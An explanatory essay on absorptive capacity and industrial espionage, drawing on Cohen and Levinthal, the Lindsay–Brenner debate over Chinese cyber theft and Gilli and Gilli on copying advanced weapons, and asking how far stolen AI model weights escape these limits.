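# Absorptive capacity for stolen technology, and whether AI model weights are an exception

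## What a thief needs besides the stolen material

Thieves get much more of the value of some stolen technologies than of others. A state that obtains the drawings of a jet engine still has to make the engine, and may fail for years, whereas a company that copies a finished program can run it the same day on computers it already owns. Economists explain these differences through absorptive capacity, an organisation's ability to recognise, understand and apply outside knowledge, which depends on what it already knows. Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) developed the idea for companies that learn from their rivals. Sceptics of the Chinese cyber threat, including the political scientist Jon Lindsay, have since applied it to espionage. They distinguish between getting hold of a secret (acquisition), understanding it (absorption) and using it successfully against competitors (application),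 and argue that stolen data seldom gets through all three steps.

An AI developer's most valuable possession is a file of numbers, the model weights, which resembles both the drawings and the program. Producing the weights takes rare research skill and a great deal of equipment, but a computer can run them without the people who made them. How much a thief could do with the weights, or with anything else worth stealing from an AI developer, depends on what the thief has to supply.

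### Knowledge that stays behind

Drawings carry explicit knowledge, the part that people can set down in words, figures, formulas or code. Much of what drawings leave out is tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people and teams hold from practice and have not written down. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." His examples were swimming and riding a bicycle. A cyclist knows how to stay upright without being able to explain how she does it.

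Polanyi traced this to the way attention works. People rely on many small cues while attending to the larger thing those cues make up, and they lose the meaning of a cue when they turn their whole attention to it. So the cyclist uses the tilt of the frame without being able to report it. In his later book *The Tacit Dimension*, Polanyi extended the argument to science and counted tradition and inherited practices as a crucial part of what scientists know.

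Polanyi's tacit knowledge is knowledge that its holder cannot put into words. In wider use, the term also covers things that nobody has bothered to write down. An engineer could write down a furnace setting she had never recorded, and a thief who later stole her files would get it, but the files could not give the thief a skill like riding a bicycle.

Companies that buy technology lawfully have long paid for knowledge that isn't written down. Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano (2019), in *The Role of Technology Transfers in China’s Defense Technological and Industrial Development*, describe the "know-how" contracts through which Japanese and South Korean firms caught up with foreign competitors between the 1950s and the 1990s. These contracts covered blueprints, access to manufacturing capabilities, and exchanges of personnel. A thief who takes only the blueprints gets the part that is easiest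 to copy, and has no supplier to ask for help when a component fails.

Hiring helps less than one might expect because, according to Cohen and Levinthal, much of what a firm needs to know to use outside knowledge concerns its own routines and products, and newcomers learn that only by working there. They also report product development research which found that a unit is likely to run into greater difficulties if it simply hands its design to another unit than if the two work together. Espionage is an extreme case of such a handover, since the people who collect the documents usually do not work at the factory that has to use them, and the factory cannot ask the original designers questions.

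An organisation may understand a design completely and still lack the machine tools to make it, or the suppliers, or the customers. In a 1986 article on who profits from innovation, the economist David Teece made "complementary assets" the standard term for the equipment, staff, suppliers and products that an item needs before it is useful. One of his cases was EMI, the British company that brought the CT scanner to market. EMI had the invention and understood it, but lost the business to firms better placed to make, sell and service medical equipment.

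For their statistical work, Cohen and Levinthal used a survey of American R&D managers on six ways of keeping the gains from an innovation: patents against duplication, patents for royalties, secrecy, lead time, moving quickly down the learning curve, and complementary sales and service. Stealing documents defeats secrecy and may shorten the victim's lead time, but the victim keeps its sales force and production experience.

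### A formula for absorption

A year before the better-known article, Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, had put the idea into a formula for the growth of a firm's technical knowledge:

z = M + γ(θΣM_others + T)

- z is the amount that the firm adds to its technical knowledge in a given period.
- M is the firm's own research and development (R&D).
- ΣM_others is the R&D of all its rivals, added together.
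- θ (theta), a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the rivals' R&D that leaks out.
- T is knowledge from outside the industry, for instance from universities and government laboratories.
- γ (gamma), also between 0 and 1, is the firm's absorptive capacity: the share of all this outside knowledge that it can take in and exploit.

In Cohen and Levinthal's model, a firm's own research counts in full, while outside knowledge counts only by the fraction γ that the firm can absorb. The model describes ordinary leakage between competitors, but the same formula can treat a theft as a sudden rise in θ, the share of competitors' research that leaks out.

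An example with invented numbers shows how γ affects what a thief gains. Suppose the rivals' research comes to 100 units, none of which has leaked, and a thief then steals half of it. θ rises from 0 to 0.5, and the haul is 50 units. A thief with γ = 0.8 gains 0.8 × 50 = 40 units of usable knowledge, while a thief with γ = 0.2 gains 0.2 × 50 = 10. Even if the weaker thief stole all 100 units, it would gain only 20, half of what the stronger thief gained from 50.

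The totals differ even more, because an organisation with a high γ usually does more research of its own. If the stronger thief has M = 30, the weaker one has M = 5, and both have T = 20, then z is 30 + 0.8 × 70 = 86 for the stronger thief and 5 + 0.2 × 70 = 19 for the weaker one.

An analyst cannot look up a value for γ. *Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines* counts more than 10,000 papers, chapters and books that cited the concept of absorptive capacity in its first twenty years, and they interpreted it in many ways. Multiplying by γ also often overstates how useful partial understanding is, since a thief who understands a fifth of a set of engine drawings does not gain a fifth of the ability to build the engine. The formula is most useful for distinguishing how much a thief took from how much of it the thief can use, which people tend to confuse.

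### Why γ belongs to a date and a field

In Cohen and Levinthal's model, a firm's own R&D creates new knowledge and also builds its absorptive capacity, γ, which is its ability to use other people's knowledge. The research needed to reach a given γ depends on how hard the outside knowledge is to learn. Cohen and Levinthal expected learning to be harder when the knowledge is complex or less explicit, when each finding builds on earlier ones, when the field moves fast, and when the material does not address the firm's particular needs.

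They had no direct measure of this difficulty, so they tested the theory using R&D spending. If firms do research partly to understand the research of others, they should do more of it where useful outside knowledge is both plentiful and hard to absorb. The data covered 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturing firms from 1975 to 1977. R&D spending was higher relative to sales where managers rated basic sciences such as physics and chemistry as more relevant to their industry (a coefficient of 0.189 in one version of the estimate). For the applied sciences, whose findings are closer to what a firm can use directly, the coefficient was −0.080. Computer science, which the researchers had classed as applied, behaved like some of the basic sciences, and they suggested that its rapid pace was the reason. This evidence is indirect. Firms spend as if absorptive capacity matters to them,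 but the study does not trace any borrowed knowledge, stolen or not, into a product.

Because γ depends on past research, it changes over time. Absorptive capacity accumulates because what a firm learns in one period makes learning easier in the next. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may no longer recognise which developments matter, and may find it harder each year to catch up, a condition that Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout". A judgement that a thief absorbs foreign technology badly therefore applies only to one field at one time. For example, a country's record with jet engines in 1990 is poor evidence of how well its battery makers could absorb foreign technology in 2020.

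Absorptive capacity may differ even among organisations in the same country at the same time. Cheung and colleagues speak of the absorptive capacity of a country as a whole, which is reasonable for a defence industry under central direction. But *The network advantage* (2026), a paper on AI patenting, reports that privately owned enterprises turn knowledge from other regions into local innovation more consistently than the paper's comparison group of firms. Patents are a narrow measure because they record only what people have written down, but the result is a reason to ask which organisation would receive the stolen material.

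A thief with very high absorptive capacity, however, is probably already close to the frontier and so has less to gain. Aghion and Jaravel's *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* uses a model in which the growth a country gets from imitation equals the intensity of its imitation multiplied by (1/a − 1), where a is its productivity as a fraction of the world's best. The bracket equals 1 at a = 0.5 and 0.25 at a = 0.8, so for the same intensity the country further behind gains four times as much. But the intensity may fall as the gap widens, because a country further behind needs more skilled workers to catch up and has fewer of them. Aghion and Jaravel conclude that lagging countries with little absorptive capacity can fall further behind as the frontier advances. On this reasoning, the thief with most to gain is some way behind its victim but still able to follow what the victim is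 doing.

The most relevant exception here is an extreme case that Cohen and Levinthal allow for, in which anyone can assimilate outside knowledge without specialised expertise. A firm's own research then has no effect on its absorptive capacity. They also expected innovations to spread faster when equipment fully incorporates them than when users must bring expertise, and gave "user friendly" computers as an example. The buyer of such a computer can use the engineers' knowledge without having it. Whether model weights are a similar case depends on what they are and how they are made.

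### Training, weights and inference

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very long calculation that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The weights are the numbers in that calculation that determine what the model does, and training is the process that sets them.

A toy model with a single weight can show the steps of training. It calculates output = weight × input, and its developer wants an input of 2 to give 10 and an input of 3 to give 15. The weight starts at an arbitrary value of 1, so an input of 2 gives 2, which is 8 too low. The training program adds one tenth of the error times the input, 0.1 × 8 × 2 = 1.6, which raises the weight to 2.6. A second correction on the same example raises it to 3.56. After a dozen corrections it is 4.99, close enough to the right answer of 5.

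Developers train large language models the same way, but with many billions of weights. They split text into fragments called tokens and have the model predict the next one. They measure the error and adjust every weight slightly to reduce it. They repeat this over trillions of tokens, for weeks or months, on thousands of accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs built for these calculations. They then shape the behaviour and skills of this base model through further training, called post-training, using material such as example answers, human ratings or problems with checkable solutions. When post-training ends, the weights stop changing and the developer has a file containing them. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, about the capacity of an ordinary external drive.

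Inference means running the trained model to produce outputs. For the toy model, this is one multiplication. For a large model, a program loads the weights into the memory of one or more accelerators, performs the calculation on the user's text, picks the next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This doesn't require the training data or an understanding of why the weights have the values they do.

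The toy also helps to separate four things that someone could take from an AI developer. Its weight is the number 5, and anyone who has that number and the rule for using it can do everything the toy does. Its outputs are the answers it gives, and anyone who sees that 2 gives 10 can work out the 5 without breaking into the developer's computers. A large model's weights can't be worked out as easily from its answers, but a rival can train its own model on those answers to imitate the original, which is called distillation.

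An algorithmic insight is an idea about architecture (the arrangement of the calculation) or about training that people can state in words, formulas or code. In the toy, it is the rule that corrects the weight in proportion to the error. That rule fits on one line and would also work for a toy that has to learn to multiply by 7, for which the stolen 5 is useless. Training know-how, which is harder to put into words, consists of the data choices, settings, debugging experience and operating skill that make a large training run succeed. The toy's developer had to choose one tenth as the setting. With six tenths, the weight would have jumped from 1 to 10.6, then to −2.84, and swung wider with every correction. Anyone who knows the right setting can write it down, but knowing what to try when a run on thousands of chips starts to swing is more like the skill of Polanyi's cyclist, who can't fully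 explain how he keeps his balance.

These differences are large enough that a single verdict on "stolen AI" would hide most of what matters. Four questions can be put to each kind of material:

1. Does it work as taken? A finished program does and engine drawings do not. Something that works at once gives the thief a use for it even before anyone there understands it.
2. What equipment does it need? These are complementary assets in the physical sense, such as accelerators, power and data centres, and a thief who understands everything may still be short of them.
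3. What skill does it need? This is the question about γ, and the answer may differ for running the material, adapting it and building a successor to it.
4. How soon does it lose its value? The formula covers a single period and has no term for ageing, though Cohen and Levinthal do exclude from their definition of a spillover any knowledge whose advantage the original owner has already used up. Time is also the natural unit for the gain. The CIA judged in 1985, in an assessment that Cheung and colleagues cite, that stolen Western technology could save Soviet weapons projects up to two years if they were well advanced and up to five if they were at an earlier stage. Savings of that size mean most where a design stays in service for decades. In a field where developers replace their best products within months, a thief who needs a year to make use of the material may end up with something it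 could by then have built or bought.

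## The argument that China gains little from stolen data

In the early 2010s, American officials and security companies usually described Chinese cyber espionage by its scale. The security company Mandiant reported in 2013 that one Chinese military unit had taken hundreds of terabytes from at least 141 companies in 20 sectors. Hudson Institute's *China's Cyber Spies Are Stealing More Than Secrets* repeats these figures. In July 2012 General Keith Alexander, who led the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command, called cyber espionage the "greatest transfer of wealth in history". He did not name China, but the analyst James Mulvenon quoted him in testimony on Chinese hacking. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that an independent commission put American losses from intellectual property theft at more than $300 billion a year and attributed 50 to 80 per cent of the theft to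 China. The Council cautions that the effect on American competitiveness is hard to measure.

These figures describe the data taken from American computers or the losses of American companies. Calling the loss a transfer assumes that China gained as much as the companies lost, which Jon Lindsay disputed. In *The Impact of China on Cybersecurity* (2015), he argued that Americans exaggerated the Chinese threat in every category, from military cyberattack to the loss of commercial secrets. He accepted that China was actively infiltrating foreign targets but called its ability to absorb the stolen data "questionable", especially at the most competitive end of industry. He restated the case in a May 2015 policy brief, *Exaggerating the Chinese Cyber Threat*. Greg Austin, another scholar of Chinese cyber policy, quoted the brief approvingly in *What the US Gets Wrong About Chinese Cyberespionage*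 (The Diplomat, 2015).

### From theft to advantage

Lindsay's doubt rests on a framework for judging economic espionage that Lindsay and Cheung (2015) set out in *From Exploitation to Innovation*. It has three steps: acquisition, absorption and application. After hackers acquire the data, a network of government and industrial organisations has to process and absorb it, and companies then have to apply the result to compete successfully. Inefficiency at any step can reduce the value of the stolen data.

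Suppose hackers copy the design files for an industrial compressor. Someone has to translate the files, identify which of several versions went into production, and find engineers who can work out why the blades are shaped as they are. A factory then has to make the compressor, and a sales force has to win customers from the original maker, which has kept improving its product.

Lindsay and Cheung's case against the alarmed view comes down to four premises:

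1. Collection is only the first step. Stolen data gives no advantage until someone understands it and uses it successfully against competitors.
2. Organisations waste much of what they collect, because there is too much of it, because readers misunderstand it, and because bureaucratic divisions keep it from people who could use it.
3. Using the rest takes know-how that the stolen files do not contain.
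4. The difficulty is greatest at the most advanced end of industry, which the United States dominates.

If all four hold, China can steal a great deal without taking much competitive advantage from the United States. Some thefts could still pay off, and some companies could suffer badly, as long as the combined effect doesn't change which country leads. Lindsay went a little further in a policy brief, predicting that the United States was unlikely to suffer "death by a thousand cuts through industrial espionage".

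### How much of the haul anyone uses

China's planning documents support the view that collection is only a first step. Cheung (2014), in *The Role of Foreign Technology Transfers in China's Defense Research*, describes a strategy called "introduce, digest, absorb, and re-innovate", which the government set out in a supplement to its science and technology plan for 2006–2020. The last three stages suggest that officials did not expect foreign technology to work on arrival. The government was spending heavily on those stages, through engineering research centres, state laboratories, technology transfer centres and the recruitment of foreign experts. Chinese planners therefore saw the same obstacles as Lindsay, but they were working to remove them.

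Lindsay also wrote in the brief that China struggles to turn even legitimately obtained foreign data into competitive advantage. A thief with the same documents but no supplier to ask for help should do worse. But thieves and buyers seldom have the same documents. Western governments have long restricted sales of defence technology to China, as Cheung notes, so a thief may obtain material that no company would have been allowed to sell. That material could be worth more than a lawful purchase even if it is harder to use.

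The quantity of stolen data is also a problem for the thief. A terabyte of plain text is roughly 400 million pages, and Lindsay's brief refers to petabytes, which are a thousand terabytes each. Real hauls contain drawings, images and duplicates, so the number of pages would be lower, but still far more than any staff could read. An office that can read 10,000 documents a month would read no more than that whether hackers sent it 100,000 or a million, so the share it read would fall from a tenth to a hundredth.

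Information overload matters to the argument because the share of stolen files that a thief uses falls as the haul grows, so beyond some point more theft adds very little. A fixed rate of waste would not be enough, since a thief who always wasted nine files out of ten would still double its gain by stealing twice as much. The limit is much weaker for a thief who knows which file it wants or can search the haul well. Lindsay lists information overload among the "underappreciated" difficulties of Chinese cyber operators, but his brief gives no estimate of how many stolen files went unread.

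An outsider who reads a stolen file may also misunderstand it. Engineers write for colleagues who know the project, so the outsider may mistake an abandoned design for the current one or miss a correction that the team agreed on in conversation.

The evidence on bureaucratic divisions is more detailed. Cheung cites a 2006 assessment that China had around 400 centres for analysing and distributing scientific and technical information, with about 50,000 staff. But only about 35 of the centres belonged to central government agencies, and the centres worked overwhelmingly from open sources such as academic publications and the media. Classified intelligence from the military's collectors probably reached only the military part of the system. If so, most of the 50,000 staff would never have seen stolen files, including some who might have been able to use them.

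The same divisions affect what the hackers look for. Cheung suggests that a defence company wanting foreign information would send its request up to the state administration for the defence industry, while a military unit would use a separate chain of command. An engineer who needs one measurement may have to rely on a collector who doesn't know why it matters. Cheung says that little is known about this process, and he infers it from the hierarchical nature of the Chinese defence establishment.

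Researchers have documented the fragmentation better in the related field of cybersecurity policy. *China and Cybersecurity* (2012), a workshop report from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, includes an account by Jimmy Goodrich of the Information Technology Industry Council, an industry association. He describes Chinese agencies that defended their authority so vigorously that each ran its own scheme for certifying product security. A newcomer agency tried to unify the schemes from 2004 to 2008 but met opposition at home and abroad. Some companies responded to the duplication by skipping certification.

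Agencies that cannot agree on a certificate may well fail to share stolen blueprints, but the workshop report does not trace any stolen blueprint through them. The arrangements were also changing. In *Will China and America Clash in Cyberspace?*, published in The National Interest, Lindsay, Cheung and Derek Reveron called the Chinese system "top-down yet compartmentalized", but they also reported that Xi Jinping had created a new leading group for cybersecurity in early 2014 and chaired it himself. They doubted that it would do much for China's cyber defences. Still, bureaucratic waste depends on how a government is organised, which can change.

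### Know-how and the most advanced products

Even when a stolen file reaches the right engineer, it may not be enough to make the product. Cheung borrows a distinction from management research between potential absorptive capacity, the ability to acquire and understand outside knowledge, and realised absorptive capacity, the ability to turn it into output. He found a major bottleneck in the last stage of the process in China's defence industry, the advanced manufacturing that precise, high-technology products require, so engineers who understood a foreign component could not always get a factory to make it.

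China's C919 airliner, still in development in 2014, shows the effect in a civilian product. Chinese companies were mainly responsible for the fuselage and other less advanced parts, while Western companies supplied the engines and avionics. China had been trying for years to obtain foreign aviation technology by every available means, but it still had to buy the most sophisticated parts.

Cheung's most informative case is the collapse of the Soviet Union. He writes that before the 1990s, industrial espionage seems to have helped China's defence technology only occasionally and to a limited extent. Economic chaos in Russia and the other former Soviet republics then gave China access to their defence plants, scientists and engineers, which may have helped parts of the Chinese defence industry advance by a generation or more. The gains were largest in fighter aircraft, air-to-air missiles,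 radar, naval systems and human spaceflight.

This supports the premise about know-how, because China progressed when it had access to the people and factories as well as the documents. It also counts against any general claim that China absorbs foreign technology badly, because fighter aircraft and missiles are among the hardest things to copy, and China made some of its largest gains in both once it had the missing knowledge. Cheung added that information from the cyber domain appeared to be growing in importance.

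Lindsay uses advanced fighter aircraft to illustrate the premise that difficulty rises with sophistication. Andrea and Mauro Gilli later explained more fully why such weapons are hard to copy. The evidence available in 2015 was less conclusive than it looked, because a fighter takes many years to develop. If hackers had taken useful designs in 2010, the resulting aircraft would probably not have been in service by 2015. American dominance at that date was therefore consistent with either failed absorption or absorption still under way.

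Lindsay and Cheung also argued that relying too much on economic espionage may impede China's effort to become a leading industrial power. Pu (2015), reviewing Lindsay's article in *Article Review 38*, wrote that Lindsay thought copying American technology might deepen China's dependence on foreign technology. Cohen and Levinthal's model implies something similar, since a firm that steals instead of doing research saves money now but becomes worse at using what it steals later.

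The political scientist Richard Suttmeier described incentives of this kind in the IGCC workshop report. Government plans rewarded Chinese institutes and companies for owning intellectual property. Many could not develop their own, so they had a reason to acquire foreign technology and modify it slightly to claim Chinese rights over it. Suttmeier thought the growth of industrial cyber espionage might be one result. If he is right, some of the organisations most eager for stolen technology were the least able to build on it. But theft can also supplement research, because a company with a strong laboratory can use stolen results to choose its next experiments.

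### Brenner's reply

Joel Brenner, a lawyer who had served as inspector general of the NSA and as the US National Counterintelligence Executive, thought that Lindsay had drawn too broad a conclusion from a sound observation. In *Response to Jon Lindsay*, a draft letter to the journal that had published Lindsay's article, he accepted that stealing intellectual property doesn't necessarily bring the thief profit or market share, because using it also takes know-how. His example was the jet engine. He said China had plenty of American and Russian engines to study but still could not produce jet engines because it had not mastered the fabrication.

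He denied that this made theft a minor problem for its victims, and he gave four examples of material that China had used successfully:

- data from oil and gas exploration
- research on the testing of materials
- companies' negotiating strategies
- solar-power technology, where he said that Chinese thieves had no trouble absorbing the secrets and entering Western markets.

Part of this disagreement is about what to count. Lindsay and Cheung asked whether China gained a strategic advantage, while Brenner asked whether American companies suffered serious losses. Both answers could be right. A hundred companies might each lose an important contract to a rival that had read their email, and the United States might still lead in aircraft, software and chips.

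Brenner gives little evidence that readers can check. He names no incident involving exploration data or materials tests, and on negotiating strategies he writes that more than a few companies could testify but won't. As a former head of counterintelligence, he may well know of such cases. He says companies stay silent because they fear for their brands and share prices, and because disclosure may lead to lawsuits and regulatory action. He and most of the lawyers and consultants he knew therefore believed that public reports understated the attacks. Lindsay had suspected that the reports overstated the attacks, since security companies can win business by publicising intrusions. Both biases may exist, but knowing about them doesn't establish how much use China made of the files.

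Brenner cites a public document only for the solar example. It is the American indictment of five Chinese military personnel for industrial espionage, which the Justice Department announced on 19 May 2014. An indictment can support the claim that someone stole a company's files, but it doesn't show how much those files helped Chinese manufacturers sell panels. Brenner's letter doesn't separate the effect of the theft from those of price, scale or government support.

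Replying to Brenner's letter in *Debating the Chinese Cyber Threat* (Brenner and Lindsay 2015), Lindsay argued that institutions can fail to absorb the intelligence their collectors bring them. This is a fair answer to the claim that China has "no difficulty" with certain kinds of material. A rival's negotiating position is useless if it reaches the negotiators after they have signed, or if the agency that stole it never passes it on.

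But the rejoinder supports only part of the original argument, because failing to deliver a document to the right person is a different problem from lacking the skill to use it. A government can solve the delivery problem for a theft it cares about by telling the hackers exactly what to take and whom to give it to, but such instructions would not have enabled a Chinese factory to make a jet engine. A company that does its own stealing hardly has the delivery problem.

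### Which kinds of material need absorbing

Brenner's examples are more useful when one looks at what the thief has to supply in each case, because they succeed for different reasons.

A company needs almost no new technical knowledge to use a stolen negotiating strategy. Suppose a seller asks $120 million for a mine but has told its lawyers by email that it would accept $90 million. A buyer who expected to settle at $105 million reads the stolen email, holds out for $90 million, and saves $15 million. The seller loses exactly what the buyer gains, so General Alexander's word "transfer" is accurate in this case.

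Exploration data takes more skill to interpret, but an oil company already employs people who can do it. They can use a rival's stolen surveys to decide which fields deserve a high bid and which to avoid, without learning how to run the surveys or build the instruments. The rival has already done the expensive work, and its findings about the ground are equally true for the thief.

Materials tests are a mixed case. If a stolen table of results shows that nine alloys cracked at a certain temperature and a tenth did not, the thief can skip the nine failed experiments. But making the tenth alloy may require furnace skills that the table doesn't record, in which case the thief has the same problem as the would-be maker of jet engines.

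Solar technology is different again, since manufacturing panels does take know-how. If Chinese companies absorbed stolen solar secrets easily, it was most likely because they already made panels and had the engineers and factories to use an improvement. The theft would then have succeeded because absorptive capacity was high. That is consistent with the theory and conflicts only with the assumption that China's capacity was low everywhere. Lindsay's brief itself describes China's industrial development as "uneven", which suggests that theft would succeed in some industries and fail in others.

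In his review, Pu objected that Lindsay had paid too little attention to asymmetrical strategies, by which China could cause trouble for the United States without catching up with it. Pu was writing about strategy in general, but his point also applies to espionage. A military may steal a radar's specifications to learn how to hide from it. This takes less absorption than copying the radar, because it requires engineers who understand radar but not a factory that can build one.

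Lindsay and Brenner agree about jet engines. Their dispute is mostly about which kinds of stolen material need absorbing, and to what extent. A thief who wants to make something needs skills and equipment that the documents leave out, but an organisation already in the business can often use a stolen fact immediately.

A thief can also steal a finished program that works as taken, a case that neither the recipe nor the fact quite covers. The premise about know-how fails here, because the thief can benefit from the programmers' skill without acquiring it.

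The premise about advanced industry is then much weaker too. Sophistication protects a fighter aircraft because a copier has to reproduce it part by part, but a program that took ten years of research may be no harder to run than one that took a weekend. Overload also matters much less. A terabyte of stolen documents is of little use until people have read some of it, whereas a thief with suitable software and enough accelerators can run a terabyte of model weights without reading them.

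The premise that collection is only the first step still holds, because even a working program brings no advantage until someone uses it to do something better or more cheaply than competitors can. Bureaucratic divisions could keep it from the people who would use it best, although a single working program is easier to recognise and pass on than a petabyte of mixed files. A thief who wants to build the program's successor faces the same problem as someone copying a jet engine, because the finished product may reveal little about how its makers developed it.

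## Why advanced weapons are hard to copy

Even Brenner accepted that jet engines are hard to copy. Gilli and Gilli (2019) explain more fully why such machines are hard to copy in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, an article in *International Security*. Andrea Gilli worked at the NATO Defense College and Mauro Gilli at ETH Zurich.

Gilli and Gilli challenge the "advantage of backwardness", the idea that latecomers can catch up cheaply by borrowing what the leaders have already paid to develop. They take the idea from the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron and argue that this advantage depends on two conditions. The copier must be able to acquire fairly easily the laboratories, factories and skills it needs to use foreign designs, and the leader's know-how must reach it before the weapon is obsolete. Both conditions held for the great powers of 1900, but Gilli and Gilli argue that weapons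 have since become so complex that both are much harder to meet.

### More parts, finer tolerances, later failures

A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands by the 1950s, and about 300,000 by the 2010s. Any of them may interfere with another. In an interview with Franz-Stefan Gady of The Diplomat, Mauro Gilli gave the example of a perfectly made component that corrodes because of an electrochemical reaction with the part next to it.

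A system with 300 components has 44,850 pairs of components that might interact badly. A system with 300,000 has a thousand times as many components but about a million times as many pairs, or roughly 45 billion. In most pairs, the components never affect each other, but the designers have to find the pairs in which they do.

The parts also have to fit more exactly than they once did. In a jet engine, an error of a tenth of a millimetre in the gap around a rotating part can matter. A stealth aircraft relies on its shape and coatings to avoid detection by radar, and three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make it detectable.

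Much of the complexity of advanced weapons is now in their software. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code, the F-22 has 1.7 million and the F-35 has 5.6 million. *Military Technology*, a policy brief by Gilli and Gilli (2019), cites a rate of 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines for the American aerospace industry in 2000. At that rate, the F-22's code would contain about 10,000 defects and the F-35's about 33,000, and fixing one defect may cause another.

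Engineers often discover such faults late. Computer-aided design failed to predict an aerodynamic problem in the American F/A-18 fighter, and the manufacturer needed wind tunnels, test flights and experienced engineers to solve it. Spain worked with France on submarines for years before designing its own, the S-80. When the project was almost complete, Spanish engineers found that the boat was so badly balanced that it would not be able to resurface after a dive. They had to lengthen the hull, which then did not fit the existing dock. Spain had these problems even though its lawful access to French designs and engineers gave it more help than a thief would have.

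### What the copier must already have

A country that wants to copy a modern weapon needs an advanced arms industry before stolen drawings are of much use. This was less true a century ago, when the same machine tools and skills served many industries. Rolls-Royce, then a car maker, delivered a reliable aircraft engine within a year of entering the business. Military engine makers now use machine tools more precise than any that commercial companies own or need, according to Gilli and Gilli, so a strong civilian economy is less help to a country copying weapons than it used to be.

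The Soviet Union met this obstacle in its submarine programme. The spy ring run by John Walker, an American naval officer, helped it obtain information on how the US Navy made its quiet propellers. But shaping the propellers took computer-controlled milling machines more accurate than Soviet ones. In terms of Lindsay and Cheung's three steps, the Soviet Union had completed acquisition and perhaps absorption, but it lacked a complementary asset, the milling machines.

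The second obstacle is acquiring the designers' knowledge. Designers make thousands of choices between materials, shapes and production methods, often by judgement, and they learn what works through prototypes and failed tests. Much of this knowledge is tacit, and it is spread across many people. A team of 50 engineers designed the F-117, the first stealth combat aircraft, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so any one engineer who defected from the F-35 project could explain only a small part of it.

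Gilli and Gilli's most striking evidence on this point is a case in which the United States struggled to reproduce its own technology. In the 1980s it made a material for its nuclear warheads under the code name Fogbank. When it needed more, it had kept few records of the process and almost all the experts had left. Making Fogbank again took about ten years and more than $90 million. *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019), Gilli and Gilli's shorter version of the argument for The Washington Post, gives the cost as $69 million. The case shows how much an organisation can lose when its staff leave. It is weaker evidence that nobody could have written the process down, since hardly anyone seems to have tried.

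### Germany and the Dreadnought

Gilli and Gilli test the theory by comparing two rising powers that tried to match the most advanced weapon of their day. The first is Imperial Germany. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, which made every other battleship obsolete, including Germany's. It had the firepower of two or three of its predecessors, ran on steam turbines, and was armed to fight at long range.

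Germany was poorly placed to respond. Until 1876 it had bought most of its warships from Britain, and it had little more than a decade of experience building advanced ones. Its navy had known since 1903 that other countries were considering ships armed only with big guns, but its yards kept working on older designs until late 1905. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the naval programme, had obstructed German research on turbines because he feared the cost of better ships.

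Germany nevertheless copied the Dreadnought within three to five years. By 1910–11 even German firms without foreign partners were making modern turbines. Krupp's six-inch armour plate gave about as much protection as eight-inch plate from the British manufacturer Harvey. The German navy bought a British rangefinder, tested it against a new German one, and found that they performed similarly. According to the figures Gilli and Gilli cite, 2.45 per cent of British shells and 2.3 per cent of German shells hit their targets at the Battle of Jutland in 1916. Hit rates also depend on visibility and training, so they are only a rough measure of the equipment, but these don't suggest a large German disadvantage.

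### China and the F-22

The second case is China's attempt to match the F-22, the stealth fighter that entered American service in 2005. China seemed to have the advantages that Germany had lacked. Its annual military spending rose from $23 billion in 1991 to $228 billion in 2017. Foreign aerospace companies set up joint ventures there, Russia licensed it to build the Su-27 fighter, and it obtained parts of an F-117 that crashed in Serbia in 1999. Hackers who broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 took about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters.

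China began work on its own stealth fighter, the J-20, in the late 1990s, tested it in 2010 and commissioned it in 2017. This took about 20 years, roughly as long as the F-22 had taken. The J-20 was also only modestly cheaper. Gilli and Gilli cite estimates of $100–120 million for each J-20 and $143 million for each F-22, a saving of 16 to 30 per cent, although they give the saving as 14 to 20 per cent.

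Gilli and Gilli also judge the J-20 inferior to the F-22. Its canards, the small wings ahead of the main wings, make it easier to detect from the front, and its engine nozzles make it easier to detect from behind. Unlike the F-22's engines, its engines could not sustain supersonic speed without afterburners. The evidence about its electronics is thinner. Chinese media had reported trouble with the flight-control software, and Gilli and Gilli infer that China was unlikely to have mastered the harder software that combines data from the aircraft's sensors.

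Resuming production of an advanced weapon can be expensive even for a capable country that already has the designs. Gilli and Gilli give the example of the F-22, which the United States stopped making in 2011. Six years later, the US Air Force estimated that restarting production would cost about $10 billion, a quarter of the procurement cost of 194 aircraft. This is good evidence that having the drawings is not enough to build the aircraft, but it doesn't show how much of the $10 billion would have gone on recovering lost knowledge and how much on machinery and suppliers.

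The comparison between Germany and China supports the theory but doesn't prove it. Germany was inexperienced in battleships but had some of the world's best steelmakers and chemists, so its absorptive capacity may have been higher than its naval record suggests. Gilli and Gilli would reply that this fits their argument, because a country could transfer such strengths to weapons in 1906 and mostly can't now. But with only two cases, it is hard to separate the effect of complexity from the difference between Krupp's Germany and a Chinese aircraft industry that had been building Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. The article also doesn't trace particular stolen files into the J-20, which might have been worse, or later, without them.

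### Why owning a jet engine is not enough

The engine was the J-20's clearest weakness and is also the clearest example of what a copier lacks. A turbofan draws in air with a fan, compresses part of it, burns fuel in the compressed air, and uses the hot gas to spin a turbine that drives the fan and compressor. In a modern fighter engine, the gas entering the turbine is hotter than the melting point of the blades. The blades survive because each is cast as a single crystal of nickel alloy, coated to resist heat, and cooled by air that flows out through tiny holes.

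Engineers with a jet engine and its drawings can measure the blades, analyse the alloy and count the cooling holes. But a finished blade does not fully reveal how the maker purified the metal and cooled the casting, or how many bad castings the maker scrapped. Mauro Gilli told Gady that stolen designs can leave out how to produce a material, so the drawings may not supply this information either. Impurities in a casting or slight variations in the width of the cooling holes can ruin an engine.

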